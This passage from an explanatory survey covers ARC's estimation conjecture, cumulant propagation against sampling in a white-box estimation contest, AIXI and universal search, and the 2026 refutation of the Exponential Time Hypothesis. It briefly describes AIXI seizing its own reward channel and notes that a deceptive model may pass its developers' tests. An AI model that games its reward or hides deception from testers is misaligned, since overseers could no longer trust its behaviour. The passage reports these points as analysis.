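- the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula, a generalisation of 3-SAT in which each clause contains k variables
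- the contraction of random tensors, which generalises matrix multiplication to arrays with more than two dimensions
- the covariance of the output of several linear operations in a row, even in the worst case.

After about six months of work, just as ARC was about to release its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. ARC, which was collaborating directly with OpenAI on the problem, checked the result in Lean, a system for computer-verified proofs. The counterexample uses a long chain of random maps between a fixed set of states. An input determines a starting state and which map to follow at each layer, and the final state determines the output. A program can approximate the output by storing stretches of some paths. When a new path meets a stored one, the program jumps to the end of the stored stretch.

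The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values of random functions. ARC's main conjecture concerns computation, and refuting it may also require assuming that some problem is computationally hard. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false, and they think the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

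The conjecture mattered to ARC because a finite total is a purely formal property. If every problem had a mechanistic estimator with this property, ARC could have had AI systems search for estimators with the property without first defining "mechanistic". The search would still have returned some non-mechanistic estimators, such as quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones and often outperform sampling in the same way. ARC still sometimes finds the property useful as a goal for AI systems.

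The matching sampling principle still stands, because the counterexample shows only that an estimator can't always beat sampling, and the principle doesn't require it to. Hilton and colleagues say the result made them slightly more pessimistic about the principle, and more so about finding a simple formal substitute for it. They spent about a person-year on the work and now consider that a strategic mistake, because they think they should have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. They have moved more of their effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

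## A theorem about wide networks tested at fixed sizes

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match random sampling on any network. The best support for it comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove that if such a network is wide enough, an estimator that never runs it can match sampling's accuracy with much less computation. ARC then held a public contest on the problem. Methods based on sampling tended to do best at the first network size with prizes.

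### The guarantee

The networks are multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Every layer multiplies its input by an n × n matrix of random weights and applies an activation function. The weights come from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs for a given set of weights.

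One forward pass takes about n² steps per layer. Sampling needs 1/ε² passes to reach a mean squared error of ε², so it takes time O(n²/ε²). The best method of Wu and colleagues takes O(n/ε²), a factor of n less. With n = 256 and ε = 1/256, sampling needs 65,536 forward passes. If the hidden constants are equal, the new method takes as much time as 256 passes.

The theorem has several conditions:

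- The depth L stays fixed while n goes to infinity, so the O( ) can hide any dependence on L.
- The activation functions are polynomials. The researchers believe they could extend the proof to other functions, and their experiments mostly use ReLU.
- The permitted squared error ε² is at most a constant times 1/n². For larger errors, they prove only that their method matches sampling up to a constant factor.
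- ε does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n.

The guarantee also concerns the average error over random weights, so the method may do badly on some individual networks. Hilton points out that the guarantee does not cover any particular width, which is why ARC also ran experiments.

### Pushing a distribution through the network

Sampling sends individual inputs through the network. The new method, cumulant propagation, instead sends through a summary of the input distribution, made up of its cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

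1. Start with the cumulants of the input: every average is 0, every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants by an exact formula. The covariance matrix Σ, for example, becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, approximate the new cumulants by expanding the function as a series and keeping the most important terms.
4. After the last layer, return the averages.

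Errors enter at the third step. Suppose two neurons receive standard normal inputs with a correlation of 1/16, which is 1/√n at width 256. After ReLU, their covariance is 0.0159. The first term of the series gives 0.0156, about 2% too low. But if we also use only the first term for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, we get 0.25 instead of 0.34. Correlations between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so the error in their covariance fades away, but the error in the variance remains.

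Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, without this shortcut, and do the same for similar terms at higher orders. When they removed this correction and a related one, the method's error stopped shrinking with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

With the corrections, the squared error is O(1/n^K). Storing the cumulants of order K takes n^K numbers, and updating them at one weight matrix takes about n^(K+1) steps. The researchers found a factorised representation that reduces the update to about n^K steps for K ≥ 3. Each further order then divides the squared error by n and multiplies the computation by n, up to constants.

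### Gains that shrink with depth

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each estimate with the average over 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100, sometimes more, with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

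The advantage is greater for rare events. One test, on networks with 4 hidden layers, involved estimating the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. A sample of 5,695 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing such an event.

Depth matters because every layer adds approximation errors to those it receives. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the variance of the network's output, is at most

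c_K · (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. Their experiments at width 256 roughly agree, with the error growing like L^K in deep networks. On the same scale, sampling with N forward passes has an error of 1/N at any depth. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the bound for K = 3 by eight and leaves sampling's error unchanged.

The theorem holds the depth L constant, so L/n goes to zero as the width n grows, and cumulant propagation eventually outperforms sampling. If the depth instead grew in proportion to the width, L/n would stay the same and the conjectured bound would never fall. Whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth goes to infinity is an open problem.

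### A contest with a FLOP meter

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced the contest, which ARC organized with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Phase 1, the first round with prizes, began on 18 June 2026 after a warm-up round. ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" but was very confident that someone could improve them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible method to avoid it. ARC also encouraged them to use language models, partly to find out how far such models could get on a problem with a clear score.

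A contestant submits a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average output of every neuron. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the score for one network as

squared error in the last layer × max(floor, C/B),

where B is the budget in FLOPs and C is the amount the program uses. Lower scores are better. The floor was 0.5 at first and later 0.1. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its answer with zeros.

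Under this rule, plain sampling gets about the same score whether it uses the whole budget or a tenth of it, because running half as many inputs doubles the error but halves the multiplier. Below the floor, saving more computation brings no further reward.

To prevent fast hardware or clever programming from deciding the contest, the grader counts operations instead of seconds. Contestants write their programs with flopscope, a numerical library that counts its own FLOPs. At first they could also use other software, and the grader converted its running time into FLOPs at an unfavourable rate:

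C = F + λR,

where F is the number of counted FLOPs, R is the time spent outside flopscope and λ is the conversion rate.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announces that a ban on computation outside flopscope has replaced this charge. Ordinary Python code may only choose the next operation, and may take at most 0.4 seconds per network. The rules also forbid compiled code, threads, and any computation that runs while flopscope is busy.

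The count needed this protection. ARC had warned that contestants could cheat by changing the numbers the counter keeps in memory. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of published methods, reports that one entrant found that flopscope counted multiplications but not additions in certain large operations, which roughly doubled the budget. The entrant reported the bug and declared the resulting score invalid. The organisers later removed two entries from the top of the public leaderboard whose errors were far below what any published technique could achieve.

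Contestants could also tune their programs to the networks they had seen. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether the rules allowed this and learned that every Phase 1 submission runs on 50 public and 50 private networks. AIcrowd planned to rerun the chosen submissions on new networks for the final ranking.

### Equal budgets at two network sizes

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) kept the width and raised the depth to 32 layers. Phase 2 made the networks four times wider and half as deep. The budget grew with the number of weights, so it always paid for about 65,000 forward passes:

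| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers L | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget (FLOPs) | 2.72 × 10^11 | 2.20 × 10^12 |
| FLOPs per forward pass | 4.2 million | 33.6 million |
| Forward passes within the budget | 64,850 | 65,536 |
| Sampling error, relative to variance | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 1.5 × 10^−5 |
| L/n | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| (L/n)³ | 2.0 × 10^−3 | 3.8 × 10^−6 |

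Sampling is equally accurate in both phases, relative to the variance. The conjectured bound for K = 3 is 512 times lower in Phase 2 because L/n is eight times smaller. If c₃ were 1 and the bound were exact, cumulant propagation's error would be about 130 times sampling's in Phase 1 and a quarter of sampling's in Phase 2. With an exact bound, sampling would be more accurate in Phase 1 and less accurate in Phase 2 for any c₃ between about 1/128 and 4. The theorem treats L as a constant, so it gives the same O(n/ε²) for both phases.

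The organisers' account is consistent with this calculation. AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". It then chose the wider, shallower networks to make cumulant methods more competitive, though it expected 16 layers to still be difficult for them.

Submissions for Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A contestant posted that the organisers would announce the winners on 15 November, but they had apparently published no final results for either phase by early December. The organisers' remark about sampling is therefore the only official evidence on which kind of method did better, and it covers only Phase 1.

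### The computation that O( ) leaves out

The error bound holds whether or not the method fits the budget. 504aldo, a Phase 2 contestant, reports in *Everything we tried* that the original K = 3 method takes 30n³L² FLOPs. One forward pass takes 2n²L FLOPs, so an estimate takes as much computation as 15nL passes. That is about 123,000 passes in Phase 1 and 246,000 in Phase 2, or 1.9 and 3.7 times the budget. The change of size made the method more accurate but put it further over budget, and in either phase the grader would have replaced its answer with zeros.

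The method takes so much computation because each layer creates new departures from a normal distribution, and the program has to carry all of them through every later layer. This is also why its running time grows with L² and not just L. With 504aldo directing the work, Anthropic's Claude wrote a program that reduces the cost in three ways:

- It rearranges the algebra so that each of these contributions needs about four large matrix products per layer instead of seven, without changing the answer.
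- It compresses contributions that are more than four layers old, which become simpler as they pass through the network.
- It multiplies matrices by Strassen's method, which splits each matrix into quarters and needs seven smaller products instead of eight. Wu and colleagues assume ordinary multiplication in their theorem, but the contest's sponsor confirmed that Strassen's method was allowed.

Together these changes reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget, about one-fifteenth of the original amount. The program also approximates part of the fourth-order cumulants using a single number per layer, which roughly halved its error. On 10 September it ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard, with a squared error of 2.13 × 10^−8. Its score was more than 200 times better than that of plain sampling, which has an error of about 1.2 × 10^−6 with the full budget.

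This is strong evidence that a cumulant method can beat plain sampling at the Phase 2 size, but it doesn't show what the winning entries did. The leaders were more accurate and used less compute, and 504aldo could not work out how.

### Measurements of the crossover

Contestants' figures also allow a rough test of the conjectured 512-fold change. In Phase 1, according to jamesrahenry's survey, one team's estimator had an error of about 2.7 × 10^−6, 77% below that of the K = 3 method. The K = 3 method's error must have been about 1.2 × 10^−5, or 18 times that of sampling with the full budget. In Phase 2, 504aldo's first K = 3 program had an error of 4.5 × 10^−8, or 1/27 of sampling's.

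The ratio between the two methods therefore changed by a factor of about 500. The close agreement with 512 is partly luck, since the figures come from different programs and test networks. The figures also compare only accuracy, because the original method would not have fitted the Phase 1 budget. Still, they make it plausible that L/n, rather than another difference between the phases, reversed the order of the two methods.

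jamesrahenry also looked for the depth at which formulas stop beating sampling, by testing five widths and seven depths. Sampling received 2n forward passes, which is about what cumulant propagation with K = 2 costs. If the formulas behave like K = 2, the two methods are equally accurate when

c₂ · (L/n)² = 1/(2n),

so the crossover depth should grow with the square root of the width. Taking the measured crossover of 32 layers at width 256 as a starting point, we can predict the others:

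| Width | Measured crossover (layers) | Predicted from width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The measurements fit the square-root rule, but the grid is too coarse to confirm it. At width 256 and depth 32, the ratio of the two errors was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38, so either method might be somewhat better there.

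The conclusion in jamesrahenry's later essay, that Phase 1 lay almost exactly on the boundary between the two approaches, is true only for small budgets. At width 256, 2n is 512 forward passes, less than 1% of what Phase 1 allowed. A K = 2 estimate can't use the remaining computation, but the scoring rule still counts it as using 10% of the budget. An estimate as accurate as 512 random passes would therefore score about 13 times worse than plain sampling. This ranking comes from the contest's 10% floor, not from the relative efficiency of the two methods.

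Several Phase 1 teams beat plain sampling by running the network on 66,048 inputs, chosen so that their directions were spread very evenly, and skipping neurons that almost never fire. Their errors were about 2 × 10^−7, a third of plain sampling's. After the organisers removed the suspicious entries, the leader had an error of 3.6 × 10^−8 but had not published a method, so it is unclear whether sampling produced the best result.

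### Two readings of Phase 1

On one reading, Phase 1 doesn't count against the theorem, because the theorem describes what happens as networks of a fixed depth get wider, and a width of 256 was too small for 32 layers. If the error of the K = 3 method continues to fall as 1/n³, a 32-layer network would need to be about 680 neurons wide for the method to be as accurate as 65,000 random passes. Even then, the original version of the method would need several times as much computation as those passes.

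On the other reading, the method's error depends too strongly on depth. Wu and colleagues agree, since they believe a method without sampling can have an error that doesn't grow with depth. The two readings are compatible, because the theorem can be true even if the method needs improvement.

Two results from Phase 1 suggest that improvement is possible. One contestant gave a formula-based method the true averages and covariances at every layer, so that errors could not accumulate. The method was then 4.7 times more accurate than sampling with equal computation. Nobody can supply the true values in practice, but the experiment shows that accumulated error, not the last step of the calculation, made the formulas less accurate than sampling. In the second result, the estimator that improved on K = 3 also had error that grew more slowly with depth, as depth to the power 2.2 instead of 2.7, though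 its error was still about eight times that of the best sampling method on the same networks.

Phase 2 is a weak test of the second reading because its networks have a much smaller L/n, so a method can do well there without handling depth any better. To test depth separately, the organisers would have to keep the width at 1,024 and add layers.

Large language models tend to be wide for their depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its L/n is 1/128, half the Phase 2 value. For a random multilayer perceptron of that shape, the original K = 3 method would take as much computation as about 18 million forward passes. If we extrapolate from the Phase 2 error, sampling with that many passes would be about as accurate as the K = 3 method. A 15-fold saving like 504aldo's would make cumulant propagation clearly more efficient than sampling, but neither the theorem nor the contest covers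 transformers or trained weights.

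## Optimal agents and universal search: the case for and against ignoring cost

In ARC's estimation contest, constant factors and the network's shape determined which method was more accurate with a fixed number of operations. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI alignment nonprofit, argued that for many alignment problems it is too early to count operations. They reasoned that if nobody can describe a solution that would work on an unlimited computer, people are still confused about what the problem is, and a resource bound only adds a second difficulty.

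The online encyclopedia Arbital presents this view in *unbounded analysis*. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem on a computer too large to physically exist, and a bounded solution is one that real computers can run. Every bounded solution is also an unbounded one, so a problem without an unbounded solution can't have a bounded one. MIRI's researchers thought that alignment lacked an unbounded solution, since nobody knew how to write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on a computer of unlimited size.

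### Chess before and after Shannon

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He concluded correctly that it contained a human player, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position determines the next move. Poe did not know how a machine could choose a move, however many gears it had.

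In 1950, in the first paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon described an exhaustive way for a program to play. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. It then works backwards, counting a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The tree of moves is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon estimated about 10^120 lines of play, which would take about 3 × 10^103 years to examine at a billion a second.

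Shannon also described what a real program might do, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It then took 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning, which skips any branch of the tree that can't affect the choice of move. Deep Blue was still searching part of Shannon's tree, so programmers knew from the unbounded solution what they were trying to approximate.

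Asking for an unbounded program also exposes undefined terms. The Arbital article imagines a programmer who believes a chess program should pick the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the moves, using random numbers as placeholders for goodness, and finally discovers that there is nothing to replace them with. Trying to write a few lines of pseudocode would have revealed this sooner. The "right translation" in ELK is still undefined in the same way.

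### AIXI and the flaws in its definition

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the nearest equivalent of Shannon's tree for agents in general. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its action as follows:

1. Consider every computer program that could be producing the observations and rewards, and discard those that disagree with what has happened so far.
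2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^−l, where l is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.
3. For every possible plan, calculate the total reward each program predicts up to some future date, and take the weighted average.
4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then start again.

No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never finish and no algorithm can always identify them. But its definition is exact, so people can work out what AIXI would do, and some of the results are alarming.

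AIXI maximises the reward signal itself, not whatever the signal is supposed to measure. It will take over the device that sends the reward if that yields more reward than doing the task. The Arbital article calls AIXI a watershed because it was the first fully specified agent in which anyone could point to a misaligned goal.

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world, connected to it only by incoming observations and outgoing actions. It therefore can't represent the possibility that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end its calculations. Nobody has a solution for an agent that is part of its environment, even with unlimited computing power. Adding a term to the formula for "the effect of actions that damage the agent" wouldn't solve the problem unless someone specified how to compute that term.

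A third flaw is that AIXI's behavior depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, and theorems about AIXI's predictions ignore this constant. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, even with unlimited computation, the constant can matter so much that a badly chosen language makes AIXI behave arbitrarily badly. For example, AIXI may start with such a high probability that deviating from some useless routine leads to permanently low reward that it never tries anything else.

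Neither faster hardware nor a limit on the agent's computation would fix these flaws. They are the best evidence for MIRI's approach, because researchers found them by studying an agent that nobody can build.

### When unlimited computation removes the difficulty

MIRI's researchers knew that a solution assuming unlimited computation can avoid the interesting part of a problem. Their example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computation, the agent could simulate exactly what the successor would do and approve the design if the results were good. They regarded this as a bad solution because an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each successor would have to be weaker than the agent that built it.

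They turn the complaint into a new requirement that the agent approve its successor on the basis of general facts, without knowing each of the successor's actions in advance. This is hard even for an agent that can search through all proofs in first-order logic, and MIRI had only partial solutions after roughly nine years of theoretical work.

The new requirement is in effect a resource bound, because under it the agent lacks the computing power to simulate its successor. This supports one of the main replies to MIRI, that some difficulties appear only when computation is limited. Unlike an agent with unlimited computation, a real agent may have to bet on the trillionth digit of a number before it can compute it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, since it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1. A real agent also has to decide when to stop thinking. Similarly, backdoors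 in general circuits are a serious problem only for defenders with limited computing power.

Another reply is that an unbounded solution may have no practical counterpart. A solution that needs only a finite computer is not necessarily much closer to being practical than one that needs an infinite computer. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* gives AIXI-tl as an example of a computation that needs a vast but finite machine. Hutter designed this version of AIXI to choose among programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. AIXI-tl itself needs about t × 2^l steps per decision. For l = 1,000, that is about 10^301 times as many steps as it allows each program.

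In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI by replacing the set of all programs with a much smaller family of prediction rules, and the search through all plans with random sampling. The agent learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. This gives some support to MIRI's analogy with chess, but today's most capable AI systems are based on neural networks and draw little on AIXI.

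They also show that the logical relation between the two kinds of solution doesn't determine which kind researchers find first. Gradient descent found programs that translate between languages before anyone had written down an unbounded solution to translation. This example is less reassuring for alignment, because people can test a translation by reading it, while a deceptive model may pass every test its developers think of. But nobody can run an unbounded program to find its mistakes, so some errors go unnoticed, as the Arbital article acknowledges.

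### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a definition that includes the limit from the start, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, however long it would take to find. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine. If M is the machine, E is the environment and V is the average score, the bounded-optimal program is the l that maximises

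V(l, M, E)

among all programs M can run. The score includes the consequences of acting late, so the definition needs no separate rule for how long to think. On a machine with finite memory, such a program always exists, because there are only finitely many programs to compare.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that sorts mail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter arrives every 200 milliseconds. One program for reading addresses takes 150 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 240 milliseconds and is right 97% of the time. The first is better on this machine because the second misses every deadline. On a machine 1.2 times as fast, the second takes 200 milliseconds and is better.

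Exact bounded optimality is therefore fragile, since a small change in hardware can change the answer. It's also difficult to prove for anything complicated. Russell and Subramanian introduced a weaker version, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed just as O( ) does. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

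V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n),

where kM is a machine k times faster than M, and V is now the score in the worst environment of complexity n. The program being judged gets the faster machine, and its rivals run on one that is k times slower. With the machines reversed, the condition would usually be impossible to meet, because even the best program may do worse when it has less time.

This version lets Russell and Subramanian combine programs without redoing the analysis for every machine. For example, an agent that does not know its deadline can run programs designed for time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another, and keep the latest answer. If the deadline is t, the last program to finish had a limit of more than t/4, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

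A factor of 4 is usually tolerable, but the definition allows any k. If the two mail programs were the only ones available at every size, the slow one would qualify with k = 1.2, even though it doesn't sort any mail on the actual machine. A program that needed a machine 10^301 times faster would also qualify.

### Universal search

Leonid Levin described a program with a constant of this size in 1973. His universal search solves any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding an input on which a circuit outputs 1. It needs no knowledge of how to solve the problem:

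1. Work in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. In phase i, take every program of at most i bits and run it from the beginning for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is its length. Each extra bit halves a program's time.
3. Check whatever each program outputs, and stop at the first correct answer.

Levin writes the programs in a code in which none is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^−l then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. If some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check, it will finish in the first phase where 2^(i−l) is at least t. All phases up to that point together take fewer than

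4 × 2^l × t

steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about 4 billion, or a few seconds of computing. For a 1,000-bit program, the factor 2^l is about 10^301. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, less than most useful programs.

The factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so it is a hidden constant. Universal search has the same growth rate as the fastest program for the problem, even if nobody has ever discovered that program. If P equals NP, for instance, then universal search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time whenever they exist, and has done since 1973. (If a formula has no satisfying assignment, the search never stops.)

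Universal search can overtake exhaustive search at an ordinary input size and still be too slow to use. Suppose a 1,000-bit program solves a problem with n-bit inputs in n² steps, and exhaustive search takes 2^n steps. Universal search takes about 2^1000 × n² steps, which is less than 2^n once n passes about 1,020. Inputs of that size are ordinary, but both methods would need about 10^307 steps to handle them. Whether a method is useful therefore depends on how long it takes at the crossover point as well as where that point is.

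Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5. His algorithm, from *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), starts with a formal specification of a function and computes its value for an input x. It divides its time between three tasks:

- It spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some program p computes the function within a time limit t_p(x).
- It spends 10% calculating these limits for the current input.
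- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, starting again each time so that it can switch to a better program.

The repeated starts cost up to a factor of 4, and dividing by 0.8 gives 5. The total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p,

where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to calculate the limit. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Hutter has in effect moved the enormous number from the multiplier to the additive terms. The constant d_p grows exponentially with the combined length of p and its time limit, and c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof takes 10,000 bits, c_p is at least around 2^10,000, or 10^3010 steps, and the algorithm may need them even for the smallest input.

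Hutter's algorithm needs a formal specification of the function but, unlike Levin's search, doesn't need answers that are easy to check. Neither method would therefore solve ELK, even on an unlimited computer. For well-specified problems, both show that asymptotic optimality alone is almost no evidence that a method is usable.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 are much less generic than universal search, but like it, they have running times that grow more slowly than any rival's and are useless at practical sizes. Anthropic's algorithm and OpenAI's both count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human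 input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

Universal search has always run in 2^o(n) time on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas, since it matches any other algorithm up to a constant factor. Nobody knew before October that such a growth rate was possible.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the growth rate improves so slowly. Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into a sum over a network of K nodes, where every pair shares a string of bits. With S shared bits in total, adding up every case takes about 2^S steps. The algorithm rewrites the sum, merges groups of nodes, and repeats this on the smaller network. Each level of recursion divides the exponent by √2 but squares the number of nodes required.

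With K nodes, the exponent falls by a factor of √(log₂ K), which accounts for the √(log n) in the running time. Starting from 2 nodes, ten levels require 2^1,024 nodes and divide the exponent by 32. Beating the best known algorithms on general 3-SAT formulas requires an exponent of about 10^−4 per shared bit, which by this simplified count takes 27 levels and 2^134,217,728 nodes.

Majdoddin's full calculation gives the sizes at which the proven running times would beat the best known algorithms:

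| Algorithm | Formulas | Estimated crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | All 3-SAT formulas | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | All 3-SAT formulas | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
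| OpenAI's, version with the best bound | As many clauses as variables | 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses |

These estimates leave out lower-order terms, so the true crossover points of the proven bounds could be higher. The smallest estimate, 2^420, is about 3 × 10^126, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever write down a formula large enough to reach it. By contrast, contestants could measure the crossover between sampling and cumulant propagation on real networks.

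Better constants won't help much. Majdoddin proves, ignoring lower-order terms, that no algorithm built from the same kind of grid-shaped merges can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. A usable algorithm would need an exponent that falls with a power of K instead of a power of log K. If it fell like 1/√K, for example, 100 million nodes would be enough to reach 10^−4. No known construction achieves this. Majdoddin identifies one kind of merging that the proof doesn't cover and argues that it is necessary but not sufficient for a usable algorithm.

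The older algorithms therefore remain the best at sizes people care about. The fastest ones with a guarantee take roughly 1.31^n steps, or about 5 × 10^11 for 100 variables. In practice, engineers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver guesses values for variables until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that rules out the cause. These solvers can often solve industrial formulas with millions of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

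### Which hardness results lost their support

The refutation matters mainly because theorists had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version called SETH, to show that other problems were hard. Under SETH, for every ε above zero there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies the original hypothesis, so the refutation makes SETH false too.

Fortnow lists some of the results that depended on them on Computational Complexity:

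- Finding the largest clique in a graph with n vertices, meaning the largest group in which every pair is connected, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero.
- Finding a clique of a fixed size k takes about n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.
- Checking whether any two of n vectors are orthogonal takes about n² steps if the vectors have somewhat more than log n coordinates.

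As Fortnow points out, a conclusion can be true even if the assumption behind it is false. The last two statements may therefore still hold, though they are no longer supported. The first statement is false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) includes independent set, the search for a group of vertices with no connected pairs, among the problems that gain subexponential algorithms. Finding a clique is the same problem with connected and unconnected pairs swapped.

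Many NP problems get no speedup. The best algorithms for subset sum and the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, because translating these problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same is true of several problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. A natural translation uses about n log n variables, which gives the new running time an exponent of about n · √(log n) · log log n, worse than n.

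Most of the lost lower bounds have close substitutes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A running time of 2^(n^0.99) would refute it. The new algorithms don't, because they only divide the exponent n by slightly less than √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

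Brunner and colleagues prove that if a fast translation turns a formula of size s into another problem of size L, where L is about s^b, then under the 1990 hypothesis no algorithm solves that problem in 2^(L^(1/b−ε)) steps. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, b is 2, so the 1990 hypothesis rules out an exponent of L^(1/2−ε). The old hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √L.

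The substitute can't distinguish an exponent of k from one of k log k, as several earlier results did. It also can't replace SETH where the constant in the exponent matters, as in the orthogonal vectors problem. A version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open, but theorists don't know how to derive as many lower bounds from it.

Results that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected, including those about finding small circuits in networks. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle the P versus NP question soon.

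## How to write the cost limit relative to the model

Universal search matches the fastest possible program up to a constant factor, but the constant is too large for it to be usable. A safety method can likewise meet a limit set relative to the model it is applied to and still be impractical. How much such a limit rules out depends on its form, which resources it counts, and what its constant may depend on.

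### One model under seven limits

The table applies seven kinds of limit to an example model with a trillion weights. The model uses every weight once per token, so it performs C = 2 × 10^12 FLOPs per token. Each limit covers the total compute of the model and the safety method together. The numbers in the rules are illustrative, and any hidden constant is set to 1.

| Form of limit | Rule | FLOPs allowed per token | Multiple of C | Multiple if C were 100 times larger |
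|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1.1 × C | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Constant factor | 10 × C | 2 × 10^13 | 10 | 10 |
| Additive cost | C + 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 | 1.5 | 1.005 |
| Factor that shrinks towards 1 | C + C^0.9 | 2.12 × 10^12 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
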